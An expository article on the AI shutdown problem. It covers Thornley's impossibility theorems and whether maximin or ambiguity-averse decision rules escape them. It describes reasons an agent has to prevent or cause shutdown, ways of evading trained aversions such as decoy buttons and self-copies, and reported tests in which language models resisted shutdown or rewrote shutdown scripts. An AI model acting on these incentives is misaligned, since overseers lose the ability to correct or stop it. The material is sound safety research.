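# Maximin and ambiguity-averse decision rules under the shutdown impossibility theorems

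## The shutdown problem and three theorems about it

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It is a problem in AI safety, but much of the work on it is decision theory, because the difficulty lies in what an agent's preferences give it reason to do. An agent can do more towards almost any goal while it is running than while it is off. If it is capable enough to see this and to interfere with the button, it has a reason to interfere.

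The best-known results about the shutdown problem concern agents for which a better chance of a better outcome counts in an option's favour. Some other decision rules rank options by how badly they could turn out. The simplest, maximin, looks only at each option's worst possible outcome. Related rules deal with ambiguity, meaning uncertainty to which the agent cannot attach a single probability. The exact assumptions of the impossibility results determine whether an agent that reasons from the worst case escapes them, and whether its shutdown button would be any safer if it did.

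### Origins

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) named the shutdown problem and formalised it. The paper used the shutdown button as a simple case of a wider problem, how to build a corrigible agent, meaning one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. In the model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises expected utility: it scores each outcome, weights the scores by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest total. The scores come from the agent's ordinary goal unless the button is pressed, in which case the agent gets a fixed payoff for shutting down. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the size of that payoff.

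An example shows why, though the numbers are not theirs. Suppose ordinary operation is worth 10, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent can give up 1 unit of its ordinary goal to lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. If c is the payoff for shutting down, then not interfering is worth 5 + 0.5c, lowering the probability is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, and raising it is worth 0.9 + 0.9c. So the agent lowers the probability when c is below 7.75, raises it when c is above 10.25, and leaves the button alone when c is between those figures. If interfering means giving up only 0.1 units, the agent leaves the button alone only when c is between 9.775 and 10.025. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent can make a press less likely by giving up some of its ordinary goal, it will do so for some low enough shutdown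 payoff, and if it can make a press more likely in the same way, it will do so for some high enough payoff.

An obvious repair is to set the payoff so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, and to keep adjusting it as circumstances change. Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in a version of this called utility indifference. The agent will not give up any utility, however little, to make sure that the software and machines it builds also obey the button. It also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it strange reasons to press the button itself. In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Building an arm that presses the button on tails has an expected value of 10, because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads.

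These results concern expected utility maximisers, so they might not apply to an agent that reasons from the worst case instead. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that are harder to avoid, because they apply to any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions, whatever decision rule produced those preferences.

### Thornley's model

At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. A trajectory is one full sequence of states and actions. The agent usually cannot tell which trajectory an action will lead to, so the model uses lotteries. A lottery is a set of trajectories, each with a probability. Saying that the agent "believes" or "prefers" something is shorthand, since the theorems also apply to a system that only acts as if it had beliefs and preferences.

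The probabilities in a lottery are the agent's own beliefs, and each of them is a single number. The theorems therefore do not directly apply to an agent that puts the chance of a press somewhere between 10% and 60% and has no way to narrow the range, because nothing in Thornley's model corresponds to what such an agent thinks its action will bring about. Maxmin expected utility, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability functions, is a rule for agents of this kind. Thornley also uses "state" to mean a condition of the environment at a moment, whereas decision theorists usually use it to mean a way the entire world might be, for all the agent knows.

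The action takes place in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, where the agent has three options:

- Leave: the agent doesn't touch the button, humans keep full control of it, and the agent's probability that they press it is g.
- Prevent: the agent tries to stop the pressing, which lowers the probability to f.
- Cause: the agent tries to bring the pressing about, which raises the probability to h.

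So 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. One step later, either the button is down and the agent shuts off immediately, or the button is still up and the agent carries on. By stipulation, the three actions change only the chances of these two results, not what follows them. U is the lottery the agent expects if the button stays unpressed, and P is the lottery it expects if someone presses it. Prevent then amounts to fP + (1 − f)U, meaning P with probability f and U otherwise. Leave amounts to gP + (1 − g)U, and Cause to hP + (1 − h)U.

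In that notation, U and P each stand for three lotteries. A trajectory includes the agent's own past actions, so the U that follows Prevent is strictly a different lottery from the U that follows Leave, even if everything after the choice is identical. Part of the proof of the First Theorem shows that this difference does not matter.

Thornley takes weak preference as basic and uses it to define the other relations. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it finds X at least as good as Y. It prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a preferential gap between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

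Indifference and a preferential gap look alike from outside because the agent has no preference in either case, but slightly improving one option can distinguish them. Suppose an agent whose goal is to discover facts has no preference between a short run in which it discovers 3 facts and a long run in which it also discovers 3. If the short run now yields 4 facts, an indifferent agent must prefer it, because it regarded the original two runs as equally good. An agent with a preferential gap never regarded them as equally good, so it may still have no preference between the short and long runs, even though it prefers a short run with 4 facts to a short run with 3.

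The model links the agent's preferences to its behaviour by assuming that if the agent prefers one available action to another, it reliably does not choose the worse one. Where it has no preference, the model does not determine what it will do.

### The First Theorem

Roughly, agents that prefer the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and agents that prefer it pressed will try to cause one. A proof is useful, even though this may sound obvious, because it spells out the six conditions the result depends on.

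- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next step after each action it could take now, and it uses those predictions to work out which lottery each action gives.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it chose in shutdown-influencing states. It may care very much whether someone presses the button. It just doesn't care about having tried to interfere.
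- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability from one thing to another makes no difference if the agent is indifferent between the two. An agent indifferent between X and Y is also indifferent between 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z and 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X over Y to a lower one. In symbols, for any p > q, it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers pX + (1 − p)Y to qX + (1 − q)Y.

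If all six hold, an agent that prefers some U to the corresponding P will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers some P to the corresponding U will reliably choose Cause.

The proof first shows that the agent is indifferent among the three Us. These differ only in whether the agent chose Prevent, Leave or Cause a moment earlier, and Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes the agent indifferent between any two trajectories that differ only in that choice. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends this indifference from trajectories to lotteries. The same reasoning shows that the agent is indifferent among the three Ps. Transitivity then implies that if the agent has a given preference between one U and its P, it has the same preference between every U and its P. The proof relies throughout on Option Set Independence, which ensures that the agent's preference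 between two lotteries doesn't depend on what other options are available.

Better Chances is the first of these conditions to give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. If the agent prefers U to P, then because f is smaller than g, Prevent offers a higher chance of U than Leave does, and by Better Chances the agent prefers Prevent to Leave. By the same comparison, it prefers Prevent to Cause. Backward Induction ensures that the agent sees its actions as these lotteries, and the link between preference and choice then implies that it chooses Prevent. If the agent instead prefers P to U, the same argument leads it to choose Cause.

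The proof needs Better Chances to be strict. Under a weaker principle, a higher chance of the better thing would only have to be at least as good as a lower chance. An agent could then prefer U to P and still be indifferent among Prevent, Leave and Cause, so the proof could not show that the agent reliably interferes.

Better Chances also covers a case that the theorem leaves out. If the agent has no preference between U and P, then by the "if" half of the condition it cannot prefer one chance of U over P to another. Given the other five conditions, it also has no preference among the three actions. This follows from the definitions and is not one of the three theorems. Such an agent has no reason either to fight for the button or to leave it alone, so the conditions don't determine what it does.

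Thornley looks for a condition that a designer might want an agent to violate. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead, and it is hard to see how it would be useful. Violating Transitivity or Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries might be feasible, but it is unclear why that would protect the button. Thornley dismisses the option of violating Better Chances by calling the condition "a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty". But pure maximin violates it by ignoring how likely each outcome is, and defenders of maximin are unlikely to accept that their rule is not even minimally sensible, so the condition needs more discussion than Thornley gives it.

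### The Second Theorem

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between U and P. But the Second Theorem suggests that it is hard to build an agent that never has a preference about the button. It keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, which requires the agent to rank every pair of lotteries as better, worse or exactly equal, leaving no preferential gaps.

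Under these three conditions, if the agent has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers an option to X exactly when it prefers that option to Y, and it ranks an option below X exactly when it ranks that option below Y. This is because Completeness rules out a gap, so the lack of preference must be indifference, and Transitivity implies that if the agent is indifferent between two options, it ranks both the same way against any third.

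The fact-discovering agent shows how tight this constraint is. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer, at least among trajectories of the same length. Suppose its short and long trajectories can each yield from 0 to 5 facts, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. If the agent is indifferent between the short trajectory with 3 facts and the long one with 2, it must prefer the short trajectory with 4 facts to the long one with 2, and the long one with 3 to the short one with 3. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. So it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and it must prefer one trajectory to the other in at least 30.

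Pressing the button makes a trajectory short, so the agent has a motive to prevent the press when it prefers the long trajectory on offer and to cause it when it prefers the short one. Thornley admits that the example is unrealistically neat, and a useful agent need not have exactly this pattern of preferences, but the lesson still holds for somewhat less neat patterns. An agent that makes many distinctions among trajectories of equal length will, if its preferences are complete and transitive, also make many distinctions between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley concludes only that such an agent will often interfere with the button, and does not prove that it will do so on any particular occasion.

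Of the three conditions, Completeness is the one that Thornley picked out for further work, on agents with incomplete preferences.

### The Third Theorem

So far we have assumed that interference uses none of the agent's resources. In practice it takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. The Third Theorem shows why this may not be enough to stop the agent from interfering.

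Suppose a number can represent how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep. A list of these numbers can then represent a trajectory, with "shutdown" at the point where someone presses the button. For example, in ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ the agent gets 6, then 2, and is then shut down. This representation requires Pareto Indifference, the condition that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories with the same numbers at every timestep and the same time of shutdown. The theorem also uses Option Set Independence, Completeness and Transitivity.

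The remaining ingredient is patience, a willingness to accept less now for more later. Take a trajectory ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, where i and j are the payoffs at two particular steps and a, b and c are whatever comes before, between and after them. The agent is patient about this trajectory if two things are true for some positive amounts e, k and l:

- it prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, so it would give up e early to gain ke later;
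- it prefers ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩, so it would not take an extra e early at the price of losing le later.

The theorem compares these with ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩, the same run cut off just before j. In every case where the agent is patient, it prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to the shutdown trajectory, or prefers the shutdown trajectory to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩, or both. With the first preference, the agent would accept an early loss of e to keep running, and with the second, it would pass up an early gain of e to be shut down.

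By Completeness, the agent must prefer the uninterrupted run to the shutdown run, prefer the shutdown run, or be indifferent between them. If it prefers the uninterrupted run, Transitivity combines that preference with the first half of patience to imply the early sacrifice. If it prefers the shutdown run, similar reasoning with the second half implies the other consequence. If it is indifferent, both consequences follow.

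In Thornley's example, the fact-discovering agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, with everything after that the same. Anyone who wanted facts would want it to have that preference. It then prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. If it is also indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, which differ only by a step with no discoveries, then by Transitivity it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown at the next step and find 101 facts instead, and it can use the resources that would have gone into finding those 50 to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. A more patient agent would give up more. Since impatient agents are not much use for long tasks, making the agent more useful here also makes it less safe.

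So an agent is deterred from interfering only if it would lose more than it would gain. The other natural approach is to try to train the agent to dislike interference for its own sake, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley worries that this aversion might be too narrow or too weak. An agent that has learned not to block access to the button may not have learned to avoid using decoy buttons, misleading arguments or copies of itself that ignore the button. The aversion might also be strong enough in training but not when the agent meets an unusually large prize after release. Nobody could inspect the agent well enough to rule out either problem, and the Third Theorem gives a reason to expect that a patient agent will accept losses to get around the aversion.

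### What breaking a condition achieves

The three theorems rest on different conditions, and it helps to see them side by side.

| Condition | First Theorem | Second Theorem | Third Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | yes | yes | yes |
| Transitivity | yes | yes | yes |
| Backward Induction | yes | no | no |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | yes | no | no |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | yes | no | no |
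| Better Chances | yes | no | no |
| Completeness | no | yes | yes |
| Pareto Indifference | no | no | yes |
| Patience | no | no | yes |

Only the First Theorem assumes Better Chances, so that theorem doesn't apply to an agent that violates the condition. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it will still have many preferences about the button, and if it is patient, it will still prefer making some sacrifices to stay on (or to get itself switched off) over not making them. But it is no longer guaranteed to act on such preferences when the outcome is a matter of chance.

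Thornley offers the theorems as a guide for designers. We can be no more confident that a useful agent will leave the button alone than we are that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. But violating a condition doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the button alone, because the theorems show only that the conditions are jointly sufficient for interference. An agent might violate Transitivity in a few obscure preferences and still choose Prevent every time it sees a button. Whether an agent that violates a condition is safe depends on how it violates the condition and what it does instead.

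For each condition, Thornley asks whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent open to shutdown. After what he describes as a cursory look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

### Tests of current models

Today's language models sometimes resist shutdown, at rates that vary widely with the wording of their instructions. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) interrupted thirteen models with a shutdown notice partway through a set of maths problems. Thorstad (2026), who doubts that the theorems support fears of catastrophe without further assumptions, reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google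 DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which complied at once in 7% of episodes with no advance warning, 84% with a warning, and all 1,000 episodes once the prompt clearly put shutdown first. Newer models mostly do better. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) put 63,000 shutdown requests to seven recent models, which failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in three settings. The highest single rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. When the models had no way to check that a request was genuine, the highest rate rose to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues point out that they measured compliance with a request that had already arrived, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would get a perfect score. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic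 Risk Assessment* (2026), the tested model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, though Concordia AI urges caution because models frequently showed signs of recognising the shutdown test as a test. None of these tests shows which decision rule a model follows, because a model that keeps working after a shutdown notice might be maximising something in expectation or guarding against its worst case, and the measured rate would be the same.

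## Two worst-case rules: pure maximin and maxmin expected utility

An agent can reason from the worst case in at least two ways. It can judge each option by its worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Or it can use the probabilities it knows and assume the worst only about those it doesn't. To state the second rule precisely, we need to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, risk and ambiguity.

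### Ellsberg's urns

An agent faces risk, as opposed to ambiguity, when it can attach a single probability to each possibility, as with a fair coin. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921, but many theorists doubted that it made any difference to what people do. The statistician L. J. Savage had proposed axioms for rational choice. If a person's choices obey them, an observer can work out from the person's bets how likely they think each event is, even when there are no statistics about it. If people's considered choices always obeyed the axioms, all uncertainty would in practice be risk.

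Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described bets on which many people's choices do not fit any assignment of probabilities. In one example, two urns each hold 100 balls. The known urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The unknown urn also holds red and black balls, but the bettor has no idea in what ratio. The bettor wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but they preferred to bet on the known urn for either colour.

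Suppose such a person assigned a probability q to drawing a red ball from the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for a bet on red means that q is less than 0.5. Preferring it for a bet on black means that 1 − q is less than 0.5, so q is greater than 0.5. No value of q meets both conditions.

The second example uses only one urn, with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires r > b. The second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. These choices break Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share in some event should not affect the choice between them. The second pair of bets is the first pair with a win on yellow added to both.

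Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but later experiments support them. Dean and Ortoleva (2012), in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, count ambiguity aversion among the most robust findings in the experimental study of individual choice. Many of Ellsberg's subjects still preferred the known urn when their colour made up only 49 of its 100 balls, so ambiguity aversion is more than a way of breaking ties. Ellsberg also reports that several people who had felt committed to the axioms, including Savage, decided to stand by their choices after seeing the conflict. That doesn't settle whether the choices are rational, and others who were inclined to choose the same way concluded that they shouldn't.

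Ordinary risk aversion concerns known chances, whereas ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the chances. For example, the risk-averse agents in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) take a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100 because each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. Risk aversion can't explain the urn choices, because every bet has the same two payoffs.

### Pure maximin and its two readings

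The best-known source for maximin is Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which treats statistics as a problem of choosing well without knowing the true probability distribution. In one of Wald's examples, an inspector has to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after testing a few of them, without knowing what proportion is defective. For each possible proportion, any testing procedure has an expected loss, which includes the cost of the tests. A minimax procedure minimizes the greatest expected loss across all the possible proportions. Since a loss is a negative utility, this is the same as maximizing the lowest expected utility. Wald thought this a reasonable solution when the inspector has no probabilities for the proportions.

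Wald's worst case is the worst proportion of defective goods, not the worst luck in choosing which goods to test. Once the proportion is fixed, the chance of each test result is known, and Wald averages over the results using those chances. But people also use "maximin" for a cruder rule that compares only the worst payoffs and ignores all probabilities. Ellsberg describes a "minimaxer" who follows this rule and is indifferent between two bets because their worst outcomes are identical.

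"Pure maximin" has two readings. Let f be an act, f(s) the lottery it gives in state s, and u the agent's utility function, where the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its trajectories.

- On the trajectory reading, the value of f is the lowest u(x) among all the trajectories x that have any chance of occurring in any state.
- On the state reading, the value of f is the lowest u(f(s)) among all the states s.

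Suppose one option yields a utility of 100 with a known chance of 0.99 and 0 otherwise, while another yields 10 for certain. On the trajectory reading, the first option is worth 0, so the agent takes the second, and it would do so even if the chance of getting 0 were one in a billion. On the state reading, the first option is worth 99, so the agent takes it.

The readings also differ over Ellsberg's urns. Let winning have utility 1 and losing have utility 0. Every bet might lose, so on the trajectory reading every bet is worth 0 and the agent is indifferent among them. As Ellsberg points out, a minimaxer would therefore not make the common choices. On the state reading, the answer depends on what counts as a state. If a state is a possible number of red balls in the unknown urn, a bet on red from that urn is worth 0, because the urn might hold no red balls, while a bet on the known urn is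 worth 0.5. If a state is instead the colour of the ball drawn, each bet loses in some state, so every bet is again worth 0. Anyone who applies the state reading therefore has to decide first which facts are states and which are matters of known chance.

Even when the states are set up so that the state reading favours the known urn, it is more extreme than most people. It ranks a bet on the unknown urn below a bet on a known urn with one winning ball in a hundred. Ellsberg's subjects gave up some chance of winning to avoid the unknown urn, but they switched to it once the known urn's odds became bad enough.

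A bettor who has to use the unknown urn can toss a fair coin to choose a colour. If the proportion of red balls is q, the chance of winning is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which is 0.5 for every q. The coin toss is a hedge because the bet on red does well in exactly the states where the bet on black does badly. It raises the value from 0 to 0.5 on the state reading, but doesn't change the value on the trajectory reading, because the bettor can still lose.

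The coin toss also illustrates a result of Wald's. A prior (a probability function over the states) is least favourable if the highest expected utility the agent can achieve under it is as low as possible. For a bettor who can pick either colour, the least favourable priors are those that make red and black equally likely, since any other prior makes one colour a better than even bet. Wald proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax solution also maximises expected utility for someone who holds a least favourable prior. An observer may therefore be unable to tell from one choice whether the agent used worst-case reasoning or maximised expected utility with pessimistic beliefs.

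### Maxmin expected utility

The trajectory reading ignores even the probabilities that the agent knows, and the state reading ignores any evidence about which states are likelier. Maxmin expected utility uses both. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its standard form and its standard justification. The agent has a set C of priors that it treats as possible, and it values an act f at

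J(f) = the minimum, over all p in C, of Σ p(s) u(f(s)).

J(f) is the lowest expected utility that act f has under any prior in the set C. The agent prefers f to g when J(f) is higher than J(g). The set C is convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members, and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. These two requirements are mostly for convenience, since adding the averages and the boundary to a set of priors doesn't change the lowest expected utility of any act.

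Suppose the agent thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on red from that urn is worth 0.3, the lowest chance of red. A bet on black is also worth 0.3, because the chance of black is lowest when the chance of red is 0.7. Both bets on the known urn are worth 0.5, so the agent makes the common choices. It can do so because it judges each bet by a different prior, which an expected utility maximiser never does. It would still prefer the known urn if that urn had 49 winning balls, and would switch only if it had fewer than 30.

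The rule also fits the choices about the three-coloured urn. Suppose the agent thinks anywhere from 20 to 40 of the 90 balls could be black.

| Bet | Winning balls with 20 black, 40 yellow | Winning balls with 40 black, 20 yellow | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 | 30/90 |
| Black | 20 | 40 | 20/90 |
| Red or yellow | 70 | 50 | 50/90 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 | 60/90 |

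A bet on red beats a bet on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" beats a bet on "red or yellow". Adding yellow removes all the ambiguity from the bet on black and introduces some into the bet on red.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory doesn't require C to be the set of probability functions that the evidence leaves open. In *Attitude toward imprecise information*, Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) separate an agent's information from its priors. The agent is given a set of probability functions as its information and selects which of them to reason with. An agent that selects only one maximises expected utility, and an agent that keeps the whole set is as pessimistic as the information allows. In the urn example, someone who knew nothing about the ratio but used the range from 0.3 to 0.7 would be somewhere in between. Two agents with the same evidence can therefore have different sets of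 priors, and a wide set might reflect a cautious temperament as much as a lack of evidence.

The caution applies only to uncertainty about the state. Within each state, the agent averages known chances as an expected utility maximiser would. Dean and Ortoleva developed a more general rule partly because people often depart from expected utility even when the chances are known, and maxmin expected utility can't accommodate this.

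### The six axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the rule follows from six conditions on preferences between acts, so it is more than a formula devised to fit the urns. In these conditions, a mixture of acts f and g with weight a gives, in each state s, the lottery f(s) with probability a and the lottery g(s) otherwise. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so its value doesn't depend on anything ambiguous.

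- Weak order: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. These are Thornley's Completeness and Transitivity, applied to acts.
- Certainty-independence: the agent prefers f to g exactly when it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant act.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f with a little of h is still better than g, and some mixture of h with a little of f is still worse than g.
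- Monotonicity: if what f gives is at least as good as what g gives in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent among all acts.

Most of these axioms are standard, but certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion are distinctive and together replace the usual independence axiom. The usual axiom applies to mixtures with any act, constant or not, so it rules out a preference for hedging. The agent in the urn example is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. If each bet is mixed equally with a bet on black, the red bet becomes the coin toss, worth 0.5, while the black bet remains a bet on black, worth 0.3. The usual axiom would require the agent to be indifferent between these two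 mixtures. Mixing with a constant act can't produce a hedge, because a constant act does equally well in every state. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, similarly explain that evening out utility across states leaves an uncertainty-averse agent less exposed to uncertainty about which state is likelier.

The two readings of pure maximin also differ in which axioms they satisfy. This comparison is not in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper, but it can be checked directly from the definitions. On the trajectory reading, maximin violates certainty-independence and continuity. Among three constant acts with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the agent prefers 10 to 5. Mixing each of these two equally with 0 gives two mixtures with a worst outcome of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, which violates certainty-independence.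 Any mixture of 10 with 0 is worse than 5, even if the chance of 0 is tiny, which violates continuity. The trajectory reading satisfies the other four axioms. The state reading satisfies all six because it is a special case of maxmin expected utility.

### The theorem and its proof

By Gilboa and Schmeidler's representation theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the first five axioms if and only if the agent ranks acts by J for some utility function u and some closed, convex set C of priors. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit of measurement. The set C is unique exactly when the sixth axiom also holds, because any set of priors can represent the preferences of an agent that is indifferent among all acts.

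The theorem is about patterns of preference, so an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms counts as a maxmin expected utility agent even if it never represents a set of priors internally.

The proof constructs J first and then finds C. Among constant acts, certainty-independence is the usual independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem supplies the utility function u. Continuity and the other axioms guarantee that every act is exactly as good as some constant act, and J(f) is the utility of the constant act that matches f. By monotonicity, J(f) depends only on the utilities that f yields in the different states, so we can treat f as a list of numbers, one for each state, and J(f) as the list's value. Certainty-independence implies that adding the same amount to every number adds that amount to the list's value, and that doubling every number doubles the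 list's value. Uncertainty aversion implies that if we add two lists together, the value of the total is at least the sum of their values.

We can find the priors geometrically by plotting the value of every list as a surface. The properties above ensure that this surface never curves upwards, so at any point we can rest a flat sheet that touches the surface there and never dips below it. Each sheet corresponds to a prior. Averaging the list at the point of contact with that prior gives exactly the list's value, and averaging any other list with it gives at least that list's value. C contains all these priors, along with their weighted averages and limits. For any list, every prior in C gives an average at least as high as the list's value, and at least one gives exactly that value, so the value is the minimum average over C.

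In the urn example, the surface has only two flat parts. An act that gives utility x if the ball is red and y if it is black is worth 0.3x + 0.7y or 0.7x + 0.3y, whichever is lower. The two parts meet in a crease along x = y, where the constant acts are.

The axioms refer to mixtures, so they assume that some lotteries with known chances exist. Casadesus-Masanell and colleagues removed that assumption and derived the same rule for acts that lead directly to prizes. Instead of known chances, they used sequences of prizes separated by equal steps in utility to measure utility.

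### Mixing with a constant

One consequence of the rule makes many calculations easier. If k is a constant act and a is a known chance between 0 and 1, then

J(a f + (1 − a) k) = a J(f) + (1 − a) u(k).

The derivation starts with a single state s, where the mixture gives f(s) with probability a and k otherwise, so its utility is a u(f(s)) + (1 − a) u(k). Averaging over the states with a prior p gives a times the expected utility of f under p, plus (1 − a) u(k), because k has the same utility in every state and the probabilities sum to 1. The second term is the same for every prior, so the prior that minimises the total is the one that minimises the expected utility of f, and that minimum is J(f). Gilboa and Schmeidler proved an equivalent result as a step towards their theorem.

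For example, suppose the agent has a 0.5 chance of getting a bet on red from the unknown urn and a 0.5 chance of getting a constant act worth 0.8. The bet alone is worth 0.3, so the mixture is worth 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55.

The identity can fail when the second act is not constant. An equal mix of the bets on red and black is worth 0.5, although each bet alone is worth 0.3. In general, J(a f + (1 − a) g) is at least a J(f) + (1 − a) J(g), with equality when a single prior in C is worst for both acts. So a hedge helps only if the two acts have different worst cases. The derivation also requires the chance a to be known, because if a varied from one state to another, the weights on f and k would vary too.

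### Between one prior and all of them

The size of C determines how cautious the agent is. If C contains a single prior, J is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every possible prior, it includes the one that gives probability 1 to the state where the act does worst. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so J(f) is the lowest u(f(s)), which is pure maximin on the state reading. No choice of C gives the trajectory reading, because the agent still uses the known chances to average utility within each state. But the two readings agree about acts that lead to a single trajectory in each state.

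A convenient case in between is called epsilon-contamination. Nishimura and Ozaki (2006), in *An axiomatic approach to ε-contamination*, describe an agent that is almost certain that a particular probability function is correct, but fears that it might be completely wrong and know nothing about the true one. Let p₀ be the agent's best estimate and let e be a number between 0 and 1 for the strength of the fear. C then consists of every prior of the form (1 − e)p₀ + eq, where q can be any prior at all. Since the p₀ part is fixed, the minimum is where q gives probability 1 to the act's worst state. So

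J(f) = (1 − e) × (the expected utility of f under p₀) + e × (the lowest utility of f in any state).

When each state leads to a single trajectory, the last term is the worst reachable outcome. The range from 0.3 to 0.7 in the urn example is a case of epsilon-contamination, with a best estimate of 0.5 and e = 0.4. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3 for either bet on the unknown urn, as before.

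Ellsberg had already proposed a rule with much the same form. It takes a weighted average of an act's expected utility on the agent's best estimate and its lowest expected utility on any estimate that seems reasonable. The weight on the best estimate is the agent's confidence in it. In Ellsberg's example of the three-coloured urn, winning is worth 6, the best estimate is that there are equal numbers of each colour, and any split of the 60 black and yellow balls is reasonable. With a confidence of 1/4, the bet on red is worth 2 and the bet on black only 0.5. If confidence rises to 3/4, perhaps because the agent has seen a few draws, the bet on black is worth 1.5 and the bet on red is still worth 2. As the agent learns more, its choices get closer to those of an expected utility maximiser.

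Ellsberg also considers the objection that all rules of this kind count bad possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them at whatever probability the evidence supports. Ellsberg answers that an agent may have good reason to doubt its best estimate, and that when a lot is at stake it makes sense to prefer options that don't depend heavily on that estimate being right. Such an agent acts as if the worst were somewhat likelier than it thinks, but need not believe that it will happen. This also biases the agent towards the status quo, because it usually knows the odds better for a familiar course of action than for a new one.

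The objection has more force when the worst case is both very bad and very unlikely. Suppose an option is worth −1,000 in a state with a one-in-a-million probability under the best estimate, and 10 in every other state. Its expected utility is just under 10, so an expected utility maximiser would choose it over an option worth 1 in every state. With e = 0.01, a maxmin agent values it at about 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000, or roughly −0.1, and takes the option worth 1. Evidence that made the bad state a thousand times less likely would hardly change that figure unless it also reduced e, because the extra weight on the worst state does not depend on the state's probability under the best estimate.

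## Complete and transitive preferences under worst-case rules

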